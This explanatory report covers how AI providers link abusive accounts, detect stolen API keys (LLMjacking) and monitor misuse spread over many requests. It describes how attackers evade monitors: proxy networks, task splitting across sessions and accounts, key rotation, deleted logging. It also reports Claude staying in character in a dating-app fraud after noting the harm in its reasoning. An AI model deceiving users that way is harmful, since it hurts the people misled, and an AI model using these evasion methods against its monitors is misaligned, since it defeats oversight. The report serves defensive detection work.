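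Customers of an AI model have no pages to like, so the provider has to compare other actions. Times of use are an obvious choice, but they can make unrelated people who work the same hours look linked. Suppose the day is divided into 144 ten-minute slots, and two accounts are each active in 40 of them, 30 of which coincide. Their similarity is the 30 shared slots divided by the 50 in which either account was active, or 0.6. This looks suspicious, because two accounts that picked their slots at random from the whole day would share about 11 and score 0.16. But two office workers who are each active in 40 of the 48 slots of the same eight-hour day would share about 33 by chance and score 0.71.

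Rarer events are more useful for linking accounts, such as the first use of a new template within the same few minutes or a switch of model partway through a task. Anthropic found synchronised traffic in the DeepSeek campaign it disclosed in February 2026, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interpreted these as signs of load balancing, which means spreading work so that no account is overloaded.

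Load balancing can also make linked accounts active at different times, because the software may send each request to whichever account is idle. A test for simultaneous activity would then miss the connection. The provider could instead look for handovers, such as a new account using a banned account's template and continuing its unfinished list of tasks within hours of the ban.

### Strangers merged and operators split

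Ordinary groups can look like one operator. Thirty students may sign up within the same hour, from the same university network, and paste in the same instructions from their teacher. Under the invented weights, those three attributes add 25.8 points, although they all have one cause. Adding weights is valid only when the attributes are independent both among strangers and among one operator's accounts. A provider can correct for this by estimating one weight for each common combination of attributes, or by giving less weight to the addresses of known schools and offices.

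Resellers cause a different kind of mistake, because their accounts share an operator but serve unrelated customers. The relay account that Anthropic traced to a banned account farm exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of its customers drafted an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic was right to link the account to the farm, but it would be a mistake to hold the reseller's other customers responsible for the application.

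Monitors can also mistake one operator for several, and the people who run proxy networks try hard to cause this error. Anthropic found that Alibaba's first pool of accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Residential proxies route traffic through home internet connections, so each account can appear to belong to a different household. The earlier Moonshot campaign used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as one operation.

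A provider can measure both kinds of clustering error, splits and false mergers, by counting pairs of accounts. If it finds five groups of 1,000 accounts instead of one group of 5,000, it has found only 20% of the pairs that share an operator, and it may ban one group while the other four carry on. If it merges the 5,000 with the accounts of 5,000 unrelated people who use the same coding tool, it finds every true pair, but 75% of the pairs in the cluster are false and half the accounts belong to innocent people. Raising the threshold for linking accounts makes false mergers rarer but splits more common. A provider can reasonably use loose clusters to decide what to investigate, but it should need much tighter ones before it bans anyone.

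### OpenAI's July 2026 case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The activity began on 1 July at a low volume. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four requests per user over the two days. The company investigated further and found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

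Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by that date. The Tribune's account suggests that OpenAI found many of them by looking further. If so, and if the 4,000 were part of the larger cluster, the matching requests on the two peak days pointed to only about a quarter of the users OpenAI eventually connected.

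OpenAI linked the wider cluster through patterns in the prompts. One of the operators' methods was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to transcribe it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the customer's software holds this encrypted block and returns it with later requests. If a provider issued a block to one user and received it from another, that would be very strong evidence of a link between them, because strangers have no ordinary reason to hold each other's blocks.

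Similar wording would be weaker evidence that accounts share an operator, since people can copy a technique or buy the same software. Tom's Hardware notes that independent researchers were also testing related weaknesses in early July, as the campaign was beginning. A rule that matched every attempt to recover hidden reasoning could have grouped these researchers with the people OpenAI was investigating.

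OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give the number of users linked to Moonshot, the models they targeted or the success rate. Attributing all 16,000 requests to Moonshot would go beyond OpenAI's claim. Johnson also goes slightly too far when he describes the individuals as working on Moonshot's behalf, because OpenAI's wording would also cover an employee acting without permission.

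### From linked accounts to a named company

An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that one operator runs the accounts, that the operator is a named organisation, and that the organisation trained a model on the answers the accounts collected. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A provider's own records can be enough to show that one operator runs several accounts, even if the operator's name is unknown. The best evidence is that the accounts share several rare attributes that no single innocent cause would explain, and that they remain linked when a reviewer disregards any one of those attributes.

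Naming the organisation behind a set of accounts requires evidence connecting them to its people, money or equipment. For its February disclosure, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models.

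A name in the metadata may identify the person who wrote the software rather than the person running it, and even the right person may be acting privately. Several employees using company equipment on work that matches an unreleased product would be much stronger evidence that the company was involved. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product roadmap. This is useful support but would be weak evidence alone, because anyone can read the roadmap.

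OpenAI has been similarly cautious about linking covert propaganda operations. In June 2026 it disclosed two operations that it linked to China. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced one to people who probably worked at a private technology firm with provincial government clients. OpenAI could not directly attribute the other, which produced political cartoons. One social-media account that posted a cartoon had also posted images used in an earlier operation, but OpenAI judged this overlap not enough to prove that the cartoon operation and the earlier one were connected.

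The US agencies' September advisory also said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Usage records could hardly show what a government knew, so the claim about its awareness has to rest on other intelligence.

Evidence of training is the hardest for a provider to obtain because training happens on someone else's computers. The most direct evidence would be training data, logs from a training run, or testimony from someone who worked on it. Anthropic had unusual visibility into SenseTime's work because SenseTime used Claude to monitor its training runs.

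Researchers can also compare the finished models, but detecting distillation between models is an active research area, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which had only 90 reasoning traces to work with. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* reports a study that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 unusually likely to continue Claude's reasoning text. This supports the suspicion that K3 learned from Claude's output, but it does not show which accounts, if any, supplied that output, which could have come from purchased transcripts or text on the web.

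Dates can rule out some explanations. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so the requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July came too late to help train that version, though they could have helped with a later model. The smaller volume of requests from 1 July came barely early enough to help train K3.

### Denials and undisclosed evidence

In July, Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, Tom's Hardware reports.

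The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xian's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot used those answers to fine-tune K3, because a company can fine-tune an almost finished model in days. It also does not address Anthropic's later account, in which most of the traffic went to older Opus models from May onwards.

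The outside experts Shen quotes called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They complained that officials had given no justification, and argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The legal argument could be right even if Moonshot did everything its accusers allege. The complaint about evidence matters more for attribution, and it was fair when the experts made it. Anthropic's September report has since added dates, account numbers and descriptions of the methods, but outsiders still cannot inspect the records.

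China's Ministry of Commerce has also denied the accusations. It flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Its reply to the US allegations on 9 September made the same point about distillation, according to eSecurity Planet. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but that does not settle whether these companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

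OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible, since operators could learn what to change from a published list of linking attributes. But secrecy also makes a mistaken attribution harder to correct. An independent examiner could inspect the records in confidence and report how many accounts the evidence connects to the company, and how strong that evidence is.

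Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all accused Moonshot. Their agreement is some evidence that the accusation is true, but it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. AI companies and government agencies share information about these campaigns, so an early mistake by one could reappear in the conclusions of the others.

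## Detecting the use of stolen keys

A stolen key belongs to a real customer with genuine sign-up details and no card or device in common with known abusers, so it is more useful to compare the account's current activity with its own past. If an insurer's software has called one model from the same two servers every weekday for a year, a call to a different model from a rented server abroad is worth checking, even though thousands of other customers make such calls every day.

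Attackers may steal an API key issued by the model's provider or a credential for a cloud platform that offers AI models among other services. Security companies call both kinds of theft LLMjacking.

### Documented thefts since 2024

The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described intruders who broke into a system running vulnerable web software, took its cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models at the owner's expense. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services. Brucato estimated the worst case from the cloud platform's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and four regions (groups of data centres with separate limits):

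500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This figure is what a thief could have spent, not an actual bill. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that Sysdig then watched attackers use stolen access over several months. The attackers usually made hundreds of requests per day, but they made 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024. A thief can evidently use a key lightly for some time before the cost becomes obvious.

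In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over the alleged theft and resale of access to AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials that were exposed in public sources. They used these credentials to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, then bypassed the safeguards and resold the access. They also gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order that let it seize a website the group relied on. Claims Journal (2025) reported on 27 February that Microsoft had named members in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

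Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. A stolen key can therefore carry requests from many people, as a proxy network's accounts can. These requests may look like several changes in behaviour at once, with new subjects, languages and working hours.

By 2026 the trade had grown. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group said his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but that an "ecosystem" was now emerging. His group published a report on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) summarises that report. The largest case in the article cost the victim nearly a million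 dollars in under eight hours. The security company CrowdStrike's annual threat report had described an even faster burst.

| Case | Requests | Period | Average rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sysdig, July 2024 | 61,000 | 3 hours | 6 per second |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,700 per second |
| Google and Mandiant, 2026 | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | At least 17 per second |

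In the Google case, each call cost about two dollars on average, so the thieves' customers were probably sending long tasks to expensive models. Request counts alone would understate the scale of such a theft.

### Signs that someone else has the key

A thief usually begins by finding out what the key can do. The intruders in Brucato's case deliberately sent invalid requests, because the type of error showed whether the credentials could access a model. Sysdig published a rule that looks for this error. A programmer's typing mistake would also trigger the rule, so a burst of such errors across several models is better evidence of theft than a single error.

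Permission errors are often more informative. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) is a detection rule for failed attempts to switch on a model in a customer's account. Repeated refusals could come from a thief or from an employee who lacks the right permissions, and the user's next actions help to distinguish the two. In the CrowdStrike case, described in Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, the platform at first blocked the intruder from the models. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the access requirements through the administrative console before sending the burst of requests. An employee would normally ask an administrator for access, which would leave a record.

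Some thieves test keys without causing errors. One group in the Google report took keys from public code on GitHub and checked them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A rule based on spending would miss these requests, but they would still come from a new network address. A new address is better evidence of theft when the key belongs to software than when it belongs to a person, because employees travel and a company's servers mostly stay in one place. For staff accounts, a common test is "impossible travel", which looks for logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available.

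The first use of a model or region is another sign. Thieves have a reason to use several regions because each has its own limit, which is why Brucato multiplied his estimate by four. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* describes a rule that flags one long-term key calling models in several regions. A company that adds a second region as a backup would also trigger the rule, though probably only once.

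Customers that use no AI are the easiest to protect, because even one successful call is unusual. In several incidents Mandiant investigated, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. A request to raise a usage limit is also suspicious if nobody at the company remembers making it.

Thieves also want to know whether anyone is recording their prompts. The intruders Brucato described looked up the logging settings, which an administrator or a compliance tool might do but a customer-service chatbot has no reason to do. The proxy software the intruders appeared to use is designed to refuse any AWS key that has prompt logging switched on, so logging may deter some thieves as well as provide evidence. Later attackers deleted the logging configuration, but the platform's separate access log still recorded their calls and the deletion.

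### A baseline for one customer

Spending needs a more careful comparison than a list of familiar models and networks, because it changes with the time of day and the day of the week. One simple rule compares each day's spending x with the median m for the same weekday over the previous eight weeks:

z = (x − m) / s

Here s measures how much that weekday normally varies. It can be set to 1.48 times the median distance from m, which is close to the standard deviation for normally distributed data but much less sensitive to one extreme day. Suppose the system raises an alert when z is at least 4, or when z is at least 2 and the key has started using a new model, region or network in the past week.

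The following week is invented. The customer is a company whose staff work from Monday to Friday.

| Day | Usual spending (m) | Usual variation (s) | Actual spending | z | First seen that day | Alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Monday | $400 | $40 | $430 | 0.75 | – | No |
| Tuesday | $420 | $40 | $390 | −0.75 | – | No |
| Wednesday | $410 | $40 | $470 | 1.5 | Network | No |
| Thursday | $420 | $40 | $450 | 0.75 | Model | No |
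| Friday | $360 | $40 | $340 | −0.5 | – | No |
| Saturday | $30 | $10 | $140 | 11 | Region | Yes |
| Sunday | $25 | $10 | $165 | 14 | – | Yes |

On Wednesday a thief tested the key with a few tiny requests from a new network. The rule didn't flag them, and the extra spending that day came from the company's own use. On Thursday the company's developers tried a new model, and the rule correctly didn't flag this. The thief started using the key in earnest on Saturday.

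The theft is noticeable only when Saturday's spending is compared with that of an ordinary Saturday. The $140 spent that day was about a third of normal weekday spending, so a daily limit of $500 would have produced no alert all week. The week's total was $2,385, 15% above the usual $2,065, which an accountant might attribute to growth.

The same $110 of theft on an otherwise typical Wednesday would have brought the total to $520 and z to 2.75, and the rule would have raised an alert only because the network was also new. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes a commercial system that combines signals in a similar way. The system learns the usual models, functions, network addresses, software and token volumes for each identity and account, and reports unusual volumes when other signals are also unusual. The service became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to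 SiliconANGLE (2026).

If a theft lasts too long, it can raise the baseline until the stolen use looks normal. After three weeks, at most three of the eight previous Saturdays contain stolen use, and the median still reflects the company's own spending. After five weeks, the median includes the thief's spending as well. A team can avoid this by leaving flagged days out of the baseline until someone has explained them.

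The larger difficulty is that many companies do not yet have a stable pattern of AI use. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, argues that this is the best time for hackers to slip into corporate accounts unnoticed, because businesses are only starting to work out how much AI they will use (LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times). A company that doubles its use every two months will exceed any eight-week median, and its engineers will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

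AWS gives its anomaly findings a default severity of "low", so a security team that reads only serious alerts would never see them. The rating does seem right for one unusual call, and such findings are easy to produce by accident. In Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services*, a reviewer who was testing a different feature received one for his own prompts about ten minutes after switching the service on.

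### Thefts that are too fast or too small

A daily comparison is too slow for the largest thefts. A theft that runs up nearly a million dollars in charges in under eight hours costs roughly $2,000 a minute, so even an hourly check could let through about $120,000 before its first alert. Automatic limits are more useful at this speed. In the CrowdStrike case, the platform throttled the intruder's requests after the first two minutes. AWS customers can also set a budget that withdraws permissions when spending passes a threshold.

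These protections depend on someone setting them up and reading the results. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports Google's advice that security teams should review billing data along with the finance department. An accountant may notice an unexpected charge without suspecting that a key was stolen.

Small thefts are harder to detect. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig said that an attacker who avoids very heavy use might "fly under the radar". Resellers avoid heavy use of any one key by dividing their customers' requests among many stolen keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. If such a proxy used $1,100 worth of answers a day, each owner would pay an extra $20. For the invented company, that would raise z by only 0.5 on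 a weekday and by 2 on a Saturday.

If a thief uses keys stolen from 55 customers, no single customer could reliably detect it from their bill, but the provider might notice the same network address, or the same unusual set of instructions, appearing under all 55 keys within a few days. This is the account-linking problem again, except that the accounts belong to innocent customers and the link between them leads to the thief.

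Thieves can also defeat a baseline by creating new identities inside the victim's account, because a new identity has no past activity to compare with. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who continually created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits. The monitor therefore also needs a baseline for the customer's whole account, and should treat a run of new identities as a warning sign in itself.

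### Keys used as cover for attacks

Using a stolen key to attack someone else also helps hide the thief, because suspicion falls first on the key's owner. In the three-week case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI keys during several intrusions. They used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity-verification platform and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation. One of the suspected affiliates also used the stolen access to develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

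Three weeks include 15 working days and three weekends, so there would have been many chances to detect a large change in spending against a weekly baseline. But if the owner was a heavy user, the attackers' share may have been too small to notice. A change in the subject of the requests would have been a better sign. Few companies' software suddenly starts testing other organisations' websites for weaknesses, and the provider can compare an account's recent requests with its earlier ones. This would work badly if the owner were a security company.

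A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. He targeted 42 organisations and breached at least 14. His software rotated among the keys, which let his requests blend in with those of the keys' owners. A provider that examined each key separately would have seen only part of the campaign in any one customer's activity.

Anthropic says that all the keys in the ShinyHunters cases came from customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own systems. A provider that sees attack traffic on an established account therefore has to ask whether the owner is responsible before treating them as an attacker.

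### Who holds which evidence

The provider can see a change in a customer's traffic but often cannot tell whether it is legitimate. The customer knows whether it has launched a product, hired a contractor or opened an office in another country, but it may not be monitoring its usage. When a customer reaches a model through a cloud platform, the platform holds the access logs, which show who called the model, where the call came from, and who changed the permissions beforehand. When the customer uses a key bought directly from the provider, the provider holds those logs itself.

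The platform's records have gaps. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that customers can view the last 90 days of management events by default and must set up any longer record themselves. Prompts and answers are available only if the customer has switched on a separate log, which is rarely on when intruders have activated an unused service. For Microsoft's Azure, Red Canary's *cloud service hijacking* recommends adding a gateway in front of the AI service because visibility is otherwise very limited. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, AWS's newer monitoring service collects the events it needs without the customer setting up a log, and the account owner cannot alter that collection. An intruder with the owner's permissions should therefore find it harder to interfere with the monitoring.

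How quickly these parties need to share information depends on how quickly thieves act. GBHackers (2025) reports that researchers at Entro Labs deliberately exposed working AWS keys on public sites, and attackers began probing them after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. The times below are suggestions based on that test and on the costs in the Google case.

| Who | What to pass on | To whom | How quickly |
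|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or cloud platform | Which key changed, when, and how: network, model, region, volume | Customer's security contact | Within minutes |
| Customer | Whether the activity is its own | Provider and platform | Within an hour, including weekends |
| Cloud platform | Access logs, new identities and changes in permissions | Customer, and the provider where contracts allow | The same day |
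| Customer | When the theft began and which other keys the thief could have reached | Provider and platform | Within a day, with corrections later |
| Provider | Evidence of attacks made with the key | Organisations attacked | As soon as it can identify them |

The first message should go to someone who can recognise the problem and act on it. An email sent to the billing address on a Saturday could easily go unread until Monday, and at $2,000 a minute a two-day delay would cost nearly $6 million if no limit applied. The message should also include details the customer can check, such as the last characters of the key, the new network and the time of the first call. These may let an engineer find the cause in a few minutes, while a message that mentions only "unusual activity on your account" gives her little to work with.

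Even after the key stops working, the provider needs the customer's estimate of when the theft began, which is easy to neglect. The provider uses it to separate the thief's requests from the customer's, both in the evidence it gives to the organisations attacked and in its baseline of the customer's normal use. The customer may also need the date to dispute the bill. If the investigation starts more than 90 days after the first intrusion and nobody kept a longer log, the platform's default history will no longer show how the thief got in.

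## Detecting misuse spread over many requests

Comparing an account's activity with its own past does not help when the owner has misused it from the start. The provider then has to judge the requests themselves, usually with a classifier that scores one exchange at a time. Such a classifier can miss harm that the owner has spread over many exchanges, and harm that depends on facts outside the conversation.

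### Harm that no single exchange shows

In Anthropic's dating-app case, a Chinese studio deceived users through its advertising, which promised real people on more than 20 apps when about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. They exchanged about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person, which would be normal on a companion app whose users know they are talking to software.

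The studio instructed Claude to deflect requests for photos or video calls and never to disclose that it was automated. The instructions otherwise looked like those for ordinary role-play. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. A reviewer could not have recognised the fraud without knowing what the apps promised their users. The studio also hired people to make the live video calls that the personas could not.

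In this case, signals about the accounts were more useful than the text of the requests. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts. A studio with one properly registered account would have been harder to notice.

Splitting a task into parts can hide harm that would be obvious in a single request. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations to develop malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator presented the work as ordinary web development and spread it over later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets also split its work, so that no single session revealed what the software was for.

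### Keeping a history of one user

The simplest remedy is to apply the classifier to a running history of each user's requests. It scores the first request, then the first two together, then the first three, so it judges each new request in light of the earlier ones. A busy user's history soon becomes too long for this, so the provider has to choose what to keep.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested two ways of choosing. They assumed an attacker with two models, a weak one that answers anything and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The attacker divides a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, puts these to the strong model, and has the weak model assemble the answers. The benefit to the attacker, called misuse uplift, is

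Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with both models and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model cannot answer and the strong model refuses to answer. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. When the attacker divided the questions and used GPT-5's help with the parts, it answered 50.6% correctly.

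The researchers then tried to distinguish fragments of these forbidden questions from fragments of biology and cybersecurity questions that models answer freely. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | One prompt at a time | User's most suspicious prompts together |
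|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The small classifier gained little from the extra context, while the larger general-purpose model gained a lot. A likely reason is that combining fragments takes more reasoning than recognising a forbidden subject.

Detection also depended on which requests the detector kept. A rolling window holds a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 in these tests. An attacker can push ten revealing requests out of the window by following them with a hundred about cooking. The researchers' alternative is a buffer of up to 30 requests that a first classifier scored as most suspicious, however old they are. The ten revealing requests would probably stay in the buffer, because requests about cooking score low.

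Harmless requests still made the buffer less effective. If one harmless request in 20 looks mildly suspicious, a user who has sent ten requests will probably have at most one of these, while a user who has sent 400 will have about 20. Heavy users therefore look more suspicious simply because they send more requests, and a patient attacker's few revealing requests are harder to pick out. Comparing each buffer with those of equally busy customers would partly correct for this. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account, which proxy networks are built to prevent.

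### Finding the point at which a task turns harmful

Later experiments gave the monitor an AI agent's actions as well as the user's questions. In 2025, Chen, Joshi and colleagues had built a collection of harmful agent tasks divided into innocent-looking steps, and "sequential" monitors that read the steps in order. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless steps made the tasks harder to recognise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned the collection into full transcripts and tested whether a monitor raises its first alarm at the right moment.

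They define the right time to raise an alarm as a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it achieves the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects passwords, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have almost no evidence to support it, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

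The four monitors in the table all used the same model, Gemma 4. The middle columns use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The last column is for prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the user.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | First alarm in the harm window | AUC for prompt injection |
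|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation; overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Giving the monitor the conversation's history raised its detection of divided tasks from 78% to about 95%. Having it judge the agent's actions rather than everyone's apparent intent barely lowered its performance on those tasks and made it far better at detecting injected instructions. This is a reason for providers to record tool calls as well as prompts.

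Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. An early alarm that prompts a closer look could be very useful, but one that stops the agent would interrupt its work because of weak evidence.

The monitors that judged actions had trouble with refusals too. With most of the models tested, they raised an alarm on 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A user whose request the agent has just refused may deserve attention, but the provider should not count the refusal as completed harm.

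These results come from synthetic transcripts in which one model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools. For the divided tasks, language models rather than people decided where each harm window began. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts used for testing. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed alarms on divided tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

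### Summaries of summaries

Reading whole transcripts becomes impractical when an account has thousands of them. In February 2025, Anthropic published a method called hierarchical summarisation, developed after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

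The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording the user's apparent intent and any effects outside the conversation.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and describes the overall pattern of use.
3. The model assigns a level of harm to the pattern and cites the interactions that best support its description.
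4. A person reads the flagged report, the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding whether the user has broken the rules.

If an account has 400 interactions of 50,000 tokens each, the full record is 20 million tokens, but at 300 tokens per summary the second model has to process only 120,000. Its output could show that the account had clicked the same kind of advertisement on hundreds of unrelated websites, a pattern that can't be seen in a single click.

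Under its instructions, the model should flag a list of known harms and anything else that is plainly harmful. Because of the broader instruction, Anthropic's monitoring caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the instructions did not mention them.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, about 16 of the 400 summaries in the example would be too inaccurate to rely on. Such errors would hardly affect the detection of a pattern that appears in hundreds of interactions, but a case that depended on one revealing detail could be missed at the first stage. The second-stage reports are harder to evaluate because they draw broader conclusions. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice but give no equivalent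 figure.

Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth, while Clio looks for patterns across many users. Neither method would necessarily have exposed the dating apps. A summary might have described thousands of romantic conversations under different names, but a reviewer would still have had to find out what the apps' users believed.

### More context for accounts already judged risky

A provider can save effort by looking across conversations only for some accounts. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, for accounts that the company considers higher risk, its monitors use more context to look for cyber abuse and the model refuses a wider range of requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to adjust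 which requests it refuses.

A model can answer the same question differently depending on the account's history. It might explain a software flaw to an ordinary account but refuse one that spent the previous week asking how to get into other people's servers. Examining an account's conversations together only after an initial check flags it as risky also means fewer customers are monitored this way, but someone who never triggers that check will not receive the closer review.

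An initial mistake could also reinforce itself. A security researcher wrongly classed as high risk would meet more refusals and would probably reword her questions, which might look like an attempt to evade the safeguards. To avoid this, a provider could ignore refusals caused by the stricter boundary when it reassesses the account.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's refusals. OpenAI's announcements give no detection rate for the monitoring across conversations, so the best evidence on that approach comes from academic experiments.

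### Joining fragments from different accounts

Checking each user's history does little to detect misuse when an attacker splits a task across different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack and a monitor to detect it. In the attack, a weaker model that knew the full goal gave narrow engineering jobs to agents running a stronger model. The weaker model solved 37% to 40% of a set of difficult security exercises with these agents' help, and none alone.

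The monitor processes each request as it arrives. An ordinary classifier first gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding e and finds the most similar cluster of earlier requests:

j* = argmaxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩,

where cⱼ is the centre of cluster j and ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ measures similarity. If even the best match is poor, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one and shifts its centre slightly. This is much quicker than comparing every request with all earlier conversations.

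The monitoring system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster and removes duplicates. When a new request looks suspicious enough, or several moderate scores accumulate, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Suppose this review requires either a single request that scores 0.8 or three requests in a cluster whose scores add up to at least 1.2. Three accounts might ask for a map of a network, a program that reads a password file, and a script that tests logins. If these requests score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.5, none triggers a review alone, but together they do because their scores total 1.3. Students doing a security exercise could trigger the same review, so the reviewing model has to consider innocent explanations.

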